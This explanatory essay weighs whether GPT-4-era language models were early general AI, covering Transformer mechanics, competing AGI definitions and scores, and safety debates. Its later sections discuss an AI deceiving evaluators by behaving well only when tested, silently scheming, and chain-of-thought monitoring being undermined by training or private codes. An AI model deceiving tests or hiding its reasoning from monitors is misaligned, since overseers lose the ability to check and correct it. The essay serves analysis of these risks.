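# Were GPT-4-era language models early general AI or minimal systems far from what worries safety researchers?

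## The models and the two descriptions of them

GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it. Within weeks some researchers were calling it an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but the term roughly means an AI with the breadth and competence of human thought. Other researchers held that GPT-4 and its rivals were narrow or shallow systems, far from the planning, goal-pursuing machines that worry AI safety researchers. The dispute concerns the generation of models released between late 2022 and the middle of 2024. The period began with ChatGPT, which first ran on a model called GPT-3.5, and went on to include GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 to 3, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's first Gemini models. Far more capable systems have since replaced these GPT-4-era models,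 so readers can now compare what people said in 2023 with what came afterwards.

### How the models worked

As far as outsiders know, all of these models share one basic design, the Transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. As Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a tokenizer first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The cuts can be arbitrary. The earlier GPT-3 received the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which helps to explain why such models stumbled over arithmetic.

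The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer a mechanism called self-attention weighs how much each earlier token bears on the present one, for instance which noun an "it" refers to. At the end the network assigns a score *z* to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

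*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes.

A network starts training with random parameters, so its first predictions are useless. At each step it computes probabilities for the next token in a stretch of real text, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Millière and Buckner report that the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, while Google's PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and trained on 3.6 trillion. OpenAI did not publish these figures for GPT-4. Training text on this scale covers a good part of the internet, and it may include questions that researchers later use as tests, or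 near copies of them. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a concern for almost every exam result from the period.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but isn't specifically trained to make the continuation true, useful or inoffensive. Developers therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the developers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjusted the language model's parameters so that its answers would score higher. After this tuning, ChatGPT usually answered a plain question, where a base model might have continued with more questions.

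The developers froze the parameters after training, so conversations did not change them. A running model could draw only on those parameters and the text in its context window, the longest stretch of tokens it could process at once. The computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of that length, which kept the windows short. Most models also had no long-term memory they could edit, so each new conversation started from nothing unless other software added notes from an earlier one. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on GPT-4, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes in *What Will Transformers Transform?* (2023), that the model has a limited context window and "does not learn from experience".

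Within a single context window, though, the models did something that looked much like learning. If a prompt contained a few English sentences with their French translations and then a new English sentence, the model would supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's parameters don't change and it is in effect completing a pattern. The ability surprised people because earlier machine-learning systems were bad at learning a task from a few examples, and some researchers had taken that weakness as evidence that human learning depends on more than pattern recognition.

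Two additions let the models do more. The first is chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A forward pass performs a limited amount of computation, but each written step becomes input for later passes, so a model may solve a problem over several hundred passes that it couldn't solve in one. The second is a scaffold, ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in a loop. For example, the model writes a search query, and the scaffold runs the search, puts the results into the context window and calls the model again. Investors were already funding this idea in March 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, pointed with some alarm to Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to connect language models to practically any software.

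Starting in late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which they trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The training rewarded answers that a computer could check, such as code and mathematics. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), training on checkable answers accounts for much of the later progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

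Both sides of the dispute largely accept this account of the mechanism but disagree about what it implies. Brooks wrote that the models only register correlations between words and have no model of the world. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring too much from such descriptions. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. They think experiments should determine what a network has learned by predicting tokens.

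### Early AGI, or something much less

The first description, the early-form view, is that the models were already general, if immature, and that more capable AI would grow out of them. A Microsoft team that had tested GPT-4 before its release found "sparks" of AGI in it, a phrase that Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) repeats. The nickname "baby AGI" came in the same month, in *Baby AGI is Here*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that adds "They are correct" after quoting the central claim of the Microsoft paper.

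In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made a fuller case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argue that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI because they could handle tasks they had not been trained to do. They acknowledge that the models made up court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compare them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable by modern standards but which people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison implies that later AI will do the same kind of thing as GPT-4 but better, as later computers did with ENIAC.

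On the opposing minimal view, the models were narrow or shallow, and far from the systems that worry safety researchers. Marcus (2023) replied to the ENIAC article about a week after it appeared, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The reply points out that mechanisms often turn out to have uses beyond their original purpose. The World Wide Web was created so that physicists could share papers and later proved good for shopping, but nobody concludes that it is intelligent. Marcus and Davis also object that no one can say which parts of AGI are the most important until somebody has built it. This second objection seems stronger, because it does not depend on what the models could do in 2023. Any claim about what AGI will need is still a forecast. The comparison with the web is weaker because the models, unlike the web,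 could at least sometimes carry out new tasks on request.

Two different groups hold the minimal view. The first, which includes Marcus, Yann LeCun and Brooks, doubts both the models and the predictions of catastrophe. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024 that language models could not really reason, could plan only things they had been trained on, and were not a path to human-level intelligence. He called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterous". Brooks thought people were mistaking performance for competence. He argued that someone who watches a person do one task well can safely guess what else that person can do, but that the same guess about an AI program goes badly wrong. He thought the hype exaggerated both the models' usefulness and the threat they posed.

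They doubt the danger to different degrees. Marcus told an interviewer in June 2023 that he was not very worried about extinction, "at least for now", as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. But he had also signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and he feared mediocre AI that was unreliable and widely available, as well as criminals and terrorists who might exploit it. Brooks also expected damaging misuse. The group's views on AGI have changed little since then. Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" in 2023, and he used the same words on stage in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). LeCun, speaking at Brown University (2026), called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

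The second group consists of safety researchers who take the danger of AI very seriously but expect it to come from a different design. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, considers language models basically safe at any size because he thinks they lack the general, human-like agency that makes an AI both powerful and dangerous. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, expects that language models will never become the kind of AI that transforms the world, but that something else eventually will. LeCun sees the limits of language models as one more reason to relax, but Ruthenis and Byrnes take almost no comfort from them, since the leading companies are trying to build AGI by whatever method works. Byrnes complains that people in the public debate keep treating proof that chatbots cannot take over the world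 as proof that no AI can. This second group is small. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence.

### Three questions in one

When people argued over whether GPT-4 was "baby AGI", they were usually arguing about three things at once: how broad the models' abilities were, whether more capable AI would develop from them, and how close they were to the abilities that could lead to catastrophe. IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse* (2023), which sorts the public statements of 22 experts into yes, no and maybe, shows how easily these questions are confused. Its experts range from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran AI safety researcher who saw GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, to Brooks, who thought AGI was no closer than it had been thirty years earlier.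 Yet Byrnes, writing that spring, describes Yudkowsky as very confident that AI will kill everyone but much less confident that this AI will be a language model. The two accounts of Yudkowsky are compatible, because believing that AGI is imminent leaves open what GPT-4 had to do with it.

Agüera y Arcas is the clearest example of someone who answered yes on breadth and no on danger. He thought the models of 2023 were already AGI, about as strong a claim for their breadth as anyone made. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which he wrote that year with Richards and two other academic researchers in Montréal, treats the extinction of humanity by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely. It describes the models of the day as impressive but easy to fool. It adds that AI depends on people to mine metals, build chip factories and keep power stations running, so an AI that killed them would be destroying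 what it needs to survive. These views are consistent, because a system can answer questions on every subject and still be unable to threaten anyone. Much of the article's reassurance, though, rests on the state of robotics and supply chains in 2023 and would have applied to a much cleverer AI as well, so it is only partly a judgment about what the models could do.

Whether AGI could grow out of GPT-4 depends on what counts as growing out of it. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post distinguished several claims that get treated as one: that the same network made bigger will never reach AGI, that no Transformer trained only to predict text will, and that no Transformer-based language model will, however it is trained. The distinction matters for reasoning models, which start from a base model trained to predict text and then undergo a great deal of training of another kind. Ruthenis limited his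 claim of safety to models trained with 2023 methods, while Byrnes's also covers later forms of training and scaffolding. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the 2023 post saying that he stood by it but regretted the word "plateau", because language models might keep improving at some things indefinitely, as chess programs do, and still never acquire other abilities that matter more.

### The capabilities that worry safety researchers

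Arguments for catastrophic risk depend on a few particular abilities, and a model may have broad knowledge without having any of them to a dangerous degree.

Long-range planning comes first because so much else depends on it. An AI that chooses its actions for their long-term effects can find ways around obstacles, including people who try to stop it. Ruthenis traces the whole fear to a comparison with humans. People steer the world towards their goals, cleverer people tend to do it better, and groups whose values differ only slightly have fought viciously. By this argument, a machine that planned better than any person and had slightly different goals would be a very dangerous opponent.

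Safety researchers worry about autonomous action because plans do harm only if something carries them out. As long as a person has to set each task and fix each failure, that person can also stop the work. Byrnes sets a demanding test of autonomy, in which an AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig discuss an easier test from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI must quickly turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. They thought that the models of October 2023 could in principle do every step, and that models able to complete the whole task reliably were probably imminent. So even the most committed defenders of the early-form view did not claim that models could already do this reliably.

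Strategic deception would undermine tests of every other capability, because an AI that behaves well whenever it detects a test provides little evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Ruthenis fears a system that plots silently inside the network, so it matters a good deal where a model does its reasoning. Overseers can read a plan that a model has to write out as a chain of thought, provided that the text reflects the real computation, but they cannot easily read one that forms within a forward pass. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay estimated a chance of around 15% that AI will be able to automate research and development while it is still unable to do serious hidden planning.

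The risk that AI will help people build biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or carry out major cyberattacks, is different because the AI needs no goals. It only has to supply a skill that a malicious person lacks. Marcus made a version of this point in 2023 when he wrote that the critical variable is power, which often comes down to access, and that a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. LeCun replied to such worries by citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He said it found that the models of the time made it no easier to devise a bioweapon, though he conceded that future systems were "a different story".

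The last ability on the list is automated research, especially on AI itself. If AI systems can improve their successors, progress may speed up until there is too little time between a harmless generation and a dangerous one to do much testing or pass a law. In 2023, Marcus did not regard rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility. Automated research also appeals to people who worry about the other abilities on the list. The commenter who gave the 15% estimate observed that AI researchers of merely human ability, if they were trustworthy, cheap and a hundred times faster than people, could do more work on AI safety in a year than the field has done in its history.

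## Definitions of general intelligence and GPT-4's score on them

GPT-4's results vary widely across proposed definitions of AGI. It counts as an AGI under one published definition but scores 27% under another. A critic who combined the same component scores differently got about 7%.

### Breadth, reliability and learning

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define AGI mainly by breadth, and they list five kinds of generality. Models such as ChatGPT could discuss any topic that people had written about online, and they could do many sorts of task, from summarising a text to customer support. Some could handle images or sound as well as text. The models worked in dozens of languages and could translate even between pairs for which the training data contained no example translations. They could also learn in context, so a user could describe a new task in the prompt. The article calls this instructability,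 and one of its examples is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters.

The argument depends mostly on instructability, since training on varied text might alone explain the range of topics and languages. The comparison with ENIAC also depends on it. ENIAC was general-purpose because its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which the earlier Differential Analyzer lacked. If a prompt does for a language model roughly what a program did for ENIAC, then the model can make errors and still be general.

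Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reject that last step. They agree that generality is crucial, but they argue that a model which can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough for its generality to count as AGI. They therefore rate AI systems on generality and performance separately. A system is either narrow or general, and general means that it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "No AI":

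- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow on this grid. ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini are "Emerging AGI".

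That label gives the early-form view only modest support. A general system is rated at a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They think the Competent level, which no public system had reached, best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. OpenAI's own definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, falls two levels higher, at Exceptional. They place the definition of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at Emerging, so much of the disagreement between the two articles is over whether the lowest level should be called AGI. But some of it is factual, because the ENIAC article describes the models as competent at almost any information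 task with a measurable result, which was false in 2023 by the grid's definition of "competent".

Ben Goertzel, who brought the term AGI into research as the title of a 2005 book, calls the models narrow in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023). He admits that they don't look narrow to users, because their range is broader than any individual's, and he prefers the term "closed-scope". He argues that the models could do some of the tasks for which the internet contains examples, but could not apply what they had learned to very different contexts. Human intelligence is open-ended by comparison, since a hundred years ago nobody knew how to do many of the tasks that people now describe online.

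The equiantonym request shows why this is hard to settle by example. The word is new, but the internet is full of opposites and of people counting letters, so readers will disagree about whether the task is new or a combination of two old ones. They disagree about how far a task must be from the training data before success at it counts as general. Experiments that alter familiar tasks can at least partly measure that distance.

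In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills rather than the range of skills a system has. Efficiency here means how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice. A benchmark measures only the skill. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Suppose two students get the same mark in an exam, but one read the textbook once and the other worked through ten thousand past papers. The first is more intelligent on Chollet's definition, but the mark alone can't show this.

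GPT-4-era models do poorly by this definition because they needed trillions of tokens of text to reach their level of skill. Their in-context learning counts in their favour, though it is hard to tell how much of the skill they show there they already had. Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. In *Defining Intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) reach a similar verdict on AI. They argue that the usual ways of training and testing it lead to "artificial achievement" or expertise, and they found better evidence for those than for artificial intelligence. They define AGI by the shared variance in AI systems' performance, meaning how far systems that do well at one task also do well at others. Shared variance is a property of a group of systems, so it can't give GPT-4 an individual score.

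### How GPT-4 scored 27%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 a score. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has become one of the best-known people warning about AI. The paper defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth 10 points out of 100.

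| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spotting a missing letter to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
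| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learns from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, sums and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4's subscores show that it was good with stored knowledge and text. It received full marks for common sense, science, social science, history, writing and arithmetic. It scored zero on geometry, calculus and avoiding hallucinations, the invented facts these models were known for.

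The zero for on-the-spot reasoning is the strongest evidence against the view that GPT-4 was an early form of general AI, because handling new problems is what most people mean by general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback or working out what another person knows. Yet *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* credits the Microsoft team with showing that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The marking may explain part of this conflict. The published marks are all whole points and deduction is worth only two, so a model that solves some deduction puzzles can still score zero. The scheme also describes tasks for anyone to grade by hand rather than providing a fixed test with an answer key, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals. The zero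 is best read as a judgment that GPT-4's reasoning was too weak to earn points.

It is also debatable whether hearing belongs in such a test. The argument for including it is that the definition refers to a well-educated adult, most adults can hear, and psychologists' tests include sounds. But deaf people are no less generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. A similar argument could be made for leaving out the ability to tell two musical notes apart. The boundary is a little arbitrary, since the speed section awards a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly.

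Vision raises a similar problem and a factual one. The scheme treats GPT-4 as unable to process images, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in autumn 2023 that the most popular models worked with both images and text. The 27% score therefore applies to the text-only version of GPT-4.

Lack of sight and hearing explains only part of GPT-4's low score. If a grader drops vision, hearing and the eight points of working memory that involve sounds or images, GPT-4 earns 27 of the remaining 72 points, or about 38%, and GPT-5 earns 45, or about 63%. GPT-4 still falls well short of a well-educated adult, mainly because it has no points for reasoning or for storing new memories, neither of which requires sight or hearing.

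### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Adding up ten marks assumes that a strength in one ability can compensate for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this assumption. He points out that human abilities depend on one another, so that poor working memory, for instance, limits reasoning, and that the weakest part of a complex machine often sets the limit for the whole. By this argument a system that fails completely at something essential is not general, however brilliant it is elsewhere. He therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means:

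*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score for ability *i* as a fraction of full marks, *n* is the number of abilities, and *p* controls how much imbalance between abilities lowers the overall score. GPT-4's scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.3.

When *p* is 1, the formula is the ordinary mean. The fractions add up to 2.7, and dividing by ten gives 27%.

When *p* is 0.5, each fraction is replaced by its square root, which gives 0.894, 0.775, 0.632, 0, 0.447, 0, 0.632, 0, 0 and 0.548. These average 0.393, and squaring that gives 0.154, or about 15%. (Fourati prints 16%.)

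As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten fractions. A single zero makes the product zero, and GPT-4 has four zeros, so its score is 0.

Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1 to get a single score for each model, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He notes that these scores are closer than the ordinary means to the models' results on some hard reasoning benchmarks, including one on which GPT-4 scored about 6%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can match by chance, and a different benchmark would give a different match.

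The method has a more serious weakness in its treatment of zeros. Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. GPT-5 has only one zero, for storing long-term memories, and he reports a geometric mean of 16% for the model. That figure would be 0 with a true zero and about 31% with a floor of one thousandth, so much of the result depends on the choice of floor. The same thing happens within a single ability. GPT-4 has full marks for four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero for culture, which gives it a geometric mean of 6%.

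There is a good opposing argument that strengths often make up for gaps. A deaf adult with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90% by the ordinary mean and 25% by Fourati's geometric mean, and 25% plainly describes that person less well. Memory is a harder case. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories, and says that people with such a deficit still have general intelligence. However, the deficit makes it very difficult for them to live independently.

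Software can fill some of the gaps too. A long context window can substitute for memory of earlier work, and a search tool can correct bad recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, since rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up weeks of context. But people also keep notes and look things up, so using a workaround doesn't disqualify a model if the workaround does the job. GPT-4's context window was short, so it often would not have been an adequate substitute for memory.

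So a penalty for imbalance makes sense for abilities that others depend on, such as reasoning and learning, but very little sense for hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that their total score could mislead, because an AI that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and argue against ranking minds on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. GPT-4 fits this description well, since it was trained on more text than any human could read but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before.

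### The 2026 claim in Nature

In February 2026 the scientific journal Nature published a new argument that AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from the way people judge each other. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for intelligence. People infer it from conversation and from the problems that the other person can solve, and the article holds that machines deserve the same treatment. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that it sorts the evidence into three tiers:

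- the Turing-test tier, which takes basic literacy and adequate conversation
- the expert tier, which takes gold medals at olympiads, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- the superhuman tier, which takes revolutionary scientific discoveries

On this account the leading models had reached the first two tiers. The third is unnecessary, since hardly any human reaches it.

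The article also lists things that general intelligence does not require, including perfection, mastery of every subject and a human way of working. It rejects the idea that slow learning counts against a system. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, it argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This directly challenges definitions like Chollet's. The argument works for judging what a system can do now, but less well for judging how it will cope with something nobody has prepared it for, because it won't have ten years to practice.

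The published argument is about models later than GPT-4. Johnson mentions a March 2025 test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and GPT-4, which scored nothing for geometry or calculus, was far from winning an olympiad gold medal. But GPT-4 could read, write and hold a conversation, so there is a good case that it reaches the Turing-test tier. The argument could be extended to GPT-4 on that basis, since Chen and colleagues observe that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models of 2026 provide, and most adults have never won an olympiad medal. This extension assumes, however, that reaching the lowest tier is enough by itself. Long experience of people shows that someone who converses well can usually also plan a trip or learn a new job, but in 2023 nobody had comparable grounds for assuming this of a language model.

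Several replies accuse the article of redefining AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that people who claim AGI has arrived have replaced this with high benchmark scores. However, Morris and colleagues record that Legg and Goertzel, who popularised the term, described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which is close to the definition that Chen and colleagues use. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that similar behaviour can come from different processes. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended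 to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. This difference matters in real use, where the cases with little evidence may be the ones that cause harm.

Other critics say that no amount of good behaviour could settle whether a system is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table that contains a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent at all. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) traces this worry back to the philosopher Ned Block, who argued that a system could produce human-like outputs without any real thinking. Maudlin concedes that the table would be larger than the visible universe. This makes the example a weaker guide to real models, since GPT-4 was far too small to store an answer to everything and must have computed most of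 its replies in some other way. Maudlin still seems right that a fair assessment should consider how a system works.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, takes that thought too far. He argues that there is no need to suppose a language model is intelligent, because its known mechanism, the statistical prediction of tokens, already explains what it does. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to find behaviour which that mechanism cannot fully explain. But the operations of any computer fully explain its output, so no program could ever pass, even though he says AGI is possible in principle. Millière and Buckner's point about the piano also applies here. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig anticipated this sort of objection in 2023. They call it prescriptive, since it demands that a machine be built in a certain way as well as pass the test, and they answer that if the test is not sufficient,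 people should improve it.

The dispute over agency bears most directly on safety. Chen and colleagues accept that the models of 2026 did not form their own goals or act unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence quite plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and adapting to pursue them. Whether or not it does, an AI could meet the Nature definition without having the independent drive that safety researchers fear most. Hendrycks and colleagues also define AIs that could engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or automate AI research separately from AGI, and note that some of these could arrive before AGI.

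## Arguments over whether language models resemble the systems that are feared

An AI could meet several definitions of AGI without having goals of its own, and Thane Ruthenis's 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* focuses on goals. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend. By late 2023, some researchers had concluded from studies of GPT-4-era models that the older arguments for catastrophe were wrong, since the models did not behave as those arguments seemed to predict. Ruthenis accepts the studies but still believes the arguments, because he thinks the two are about different things that are both called "AI". The computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from 2000 were also called AI, but studying them would not explain how a chatbot works.

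He argues that the feared systems plan as people do, and that language models fall outside this class because they show no hidden planning. He also says that whatever makes them safe limits what they can do, and that a small design change could remove both the limit and the safety without anyone noticing. Critics disputed every step of this argument, mostly in the comments under the essay.

### Planning as people do

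The fear starts from a comparison with people. Ruthenis puts the systems he worries about in the same class as people, a class he defines by the ability to silently predict the results of actions and search for those that achieve a goal.

A proponent of shard theory, which holds that training gives a network many habits tied to particular situations rather than one overriding goal, objected that an analogy needs a shared mechanism and that Ruthenis identifies none between people and future AIs. An analog computer, for example, can simulate a spring because similar differential equations govern both. Without a shared mechanism, the choice of which human trait to extrapolate is arbitrary. The proponent added that people also tend to care about other people and not to destroy the world.

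Ruthenis answered that nobody knows which human traits come with general intelligence, so the burden of proof should fall on the companies. He would forbid developers to test a larger or redesigned model until they had proved that it would not be a superhuman AI that would try to cause human extinction. The commenter thought this standard was much too high, but still put the chance of a huge catastrophe on the present course at 5 to 15%.

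The objection seems right about likelihood. Humans show that dangerous planners can exist, which is a good reason for caution, but they are weak evidence of how often training neural networks would produce one.

### Planning in secret or in writing

On the second step, Ruthenis sides with the optimists, who liken the fear of a scheming language model to belief in a homunculus, a tiny person who sits inside the network and plots. They see no evidence of one and argue that training would remove it, because training would favor a simpler habit of doing what people want over working out what people want in order to deceive them.

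This may be too large a concession. A later commenter pointed out that training text contains the decisions of agents, so a network that learns to predict the text might acquire some agency. In 2023 nobody could rule this out by inspecting a network, because the tools for reading its internal computation were still crude.

Another reply, which has had more influence on safety work, grants that there is no hidden planner but denies that the models must therefore be weak. It came from the commenter who saw a chance of around 15% that AI will be able to automate research and development while still unable to do serious hidden planning. That commenter imagined an AI whose individual forward passes are too limited for such planning, but which plans well by writing its reasoning down. Some people do almost all their conscious thinking as inner speech, the commenter added, and such a person could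 be an excellent researcher but a terrible schemer if they had to scheme without putting any of it into words. Another participant in the discussion of *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* thought the chance much higher than 15%, because developers like designs that can process many tokens at once, which are cheaper to train, and theorists have shown that such designs can compute only so much in a single pass. Chain of thought loosens this restriction, and a longer chain loosens it more.

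Ruthenis at first called it incoherent to suppose an AI could automate all research without being able to reason about consequences. The commenter who had estimated 15% agreed and explained that the agent as a whole would reason about consequences, but only in text. Ruthenis then said he expected this kind of written reasoning to need so much computing power that someone would find a better design first. He called this a hunch, based partly on the repeated failures of AutoGPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop.

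So the disagreement was about an engineering forecast, and his side had little support. But even if agents do reason in text, that helps overseers only if the text reflects the real reasoning. A commenter who had spent six months on that problem gave two reasons for pessimism. Developers would probably apply human feedback to the whole chain of thought, not just the answer, which pushes the reasoning towards whatever looks good to raters. They would also replace the written step with a design that passes information forward as lists of numbers, because words carry it inefficiently.

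One proposed remedy was to train only on text written by people, so that the model could not develop a private code. But a modern training run needs trillions of tokens. By the commenter's rough estimate, producing even one trillion would require a million experts to write a million tokens each, which might take years of full-time work and cost at least a hundred billion dollars. Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought was therefore possible in 2023, but ordinary commercial development could easily end that possibility.

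### What a tame system says about a stronger one

If language models do not plan in secret, they are not the kind of system that the old arguments describe. Optimists infer that AGI will be safe, while Ruthenis infers that language models are not on the way to AGI. He thinks this should be the default view, because otherwise researchers have more or less found the general theory of thinking already. He compares studying language models to studying gorilla brains. Gorillas are clever, but knowing how their brains work won't help anyone win an argument about ethics with a human.

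Critics thought this treated AGI as all or nothing. One replied with a thought experiment in which people fear an invasion by superintelligent aliens. Scientists capture an animal from the aliens' planet that is as clever as a chimpanzee, and make it as well behaved as a language model, so that it happily summarises novels. The critic argued that this would be good news, though it would not settle what the aliens would do.

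Ruthenis replied with an analogy. A pre-industrial tribe adopts a stray puppy from a nearby technologically advanced city, and it grows up to love them. The tribe concludes that the city's rulers must be kind too, while the city's dictator is already ordering soldiers to clear the region for its resources.

The critic answered that kindness was irrelevant and the important thing was that people could steer the models, which seemed to have no hidden drives. If GPT-4 had written code out of love for its operator, and had wanted to escape to make the operator happier, the critic would have been far more frightened, however sweet it was. The critic estimated that the evidence favoured, by between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, the hypothesis that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous planning. Someone who gave that hypothesis a 50% chance beforehand should move to between 60% and 67%.

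That modest shift seems about right. The puppy comparison is a good reply to anyone who relies on the models' good manners. It is a weaker reply to the argument about steering, because a puppy can do none of the work that makes the city powerful. GPT-4 could do some of the intellectual work that people do, so a closer comparison would be an animal that could already do a few of the citizens' jobs. In the same thread, Ruthenis conceded that "nearly no data" might not have been the most accurate title. His narrower core claim was that what happens in a language model's forward passes need not include everything that would happen in an AGI's thinking.

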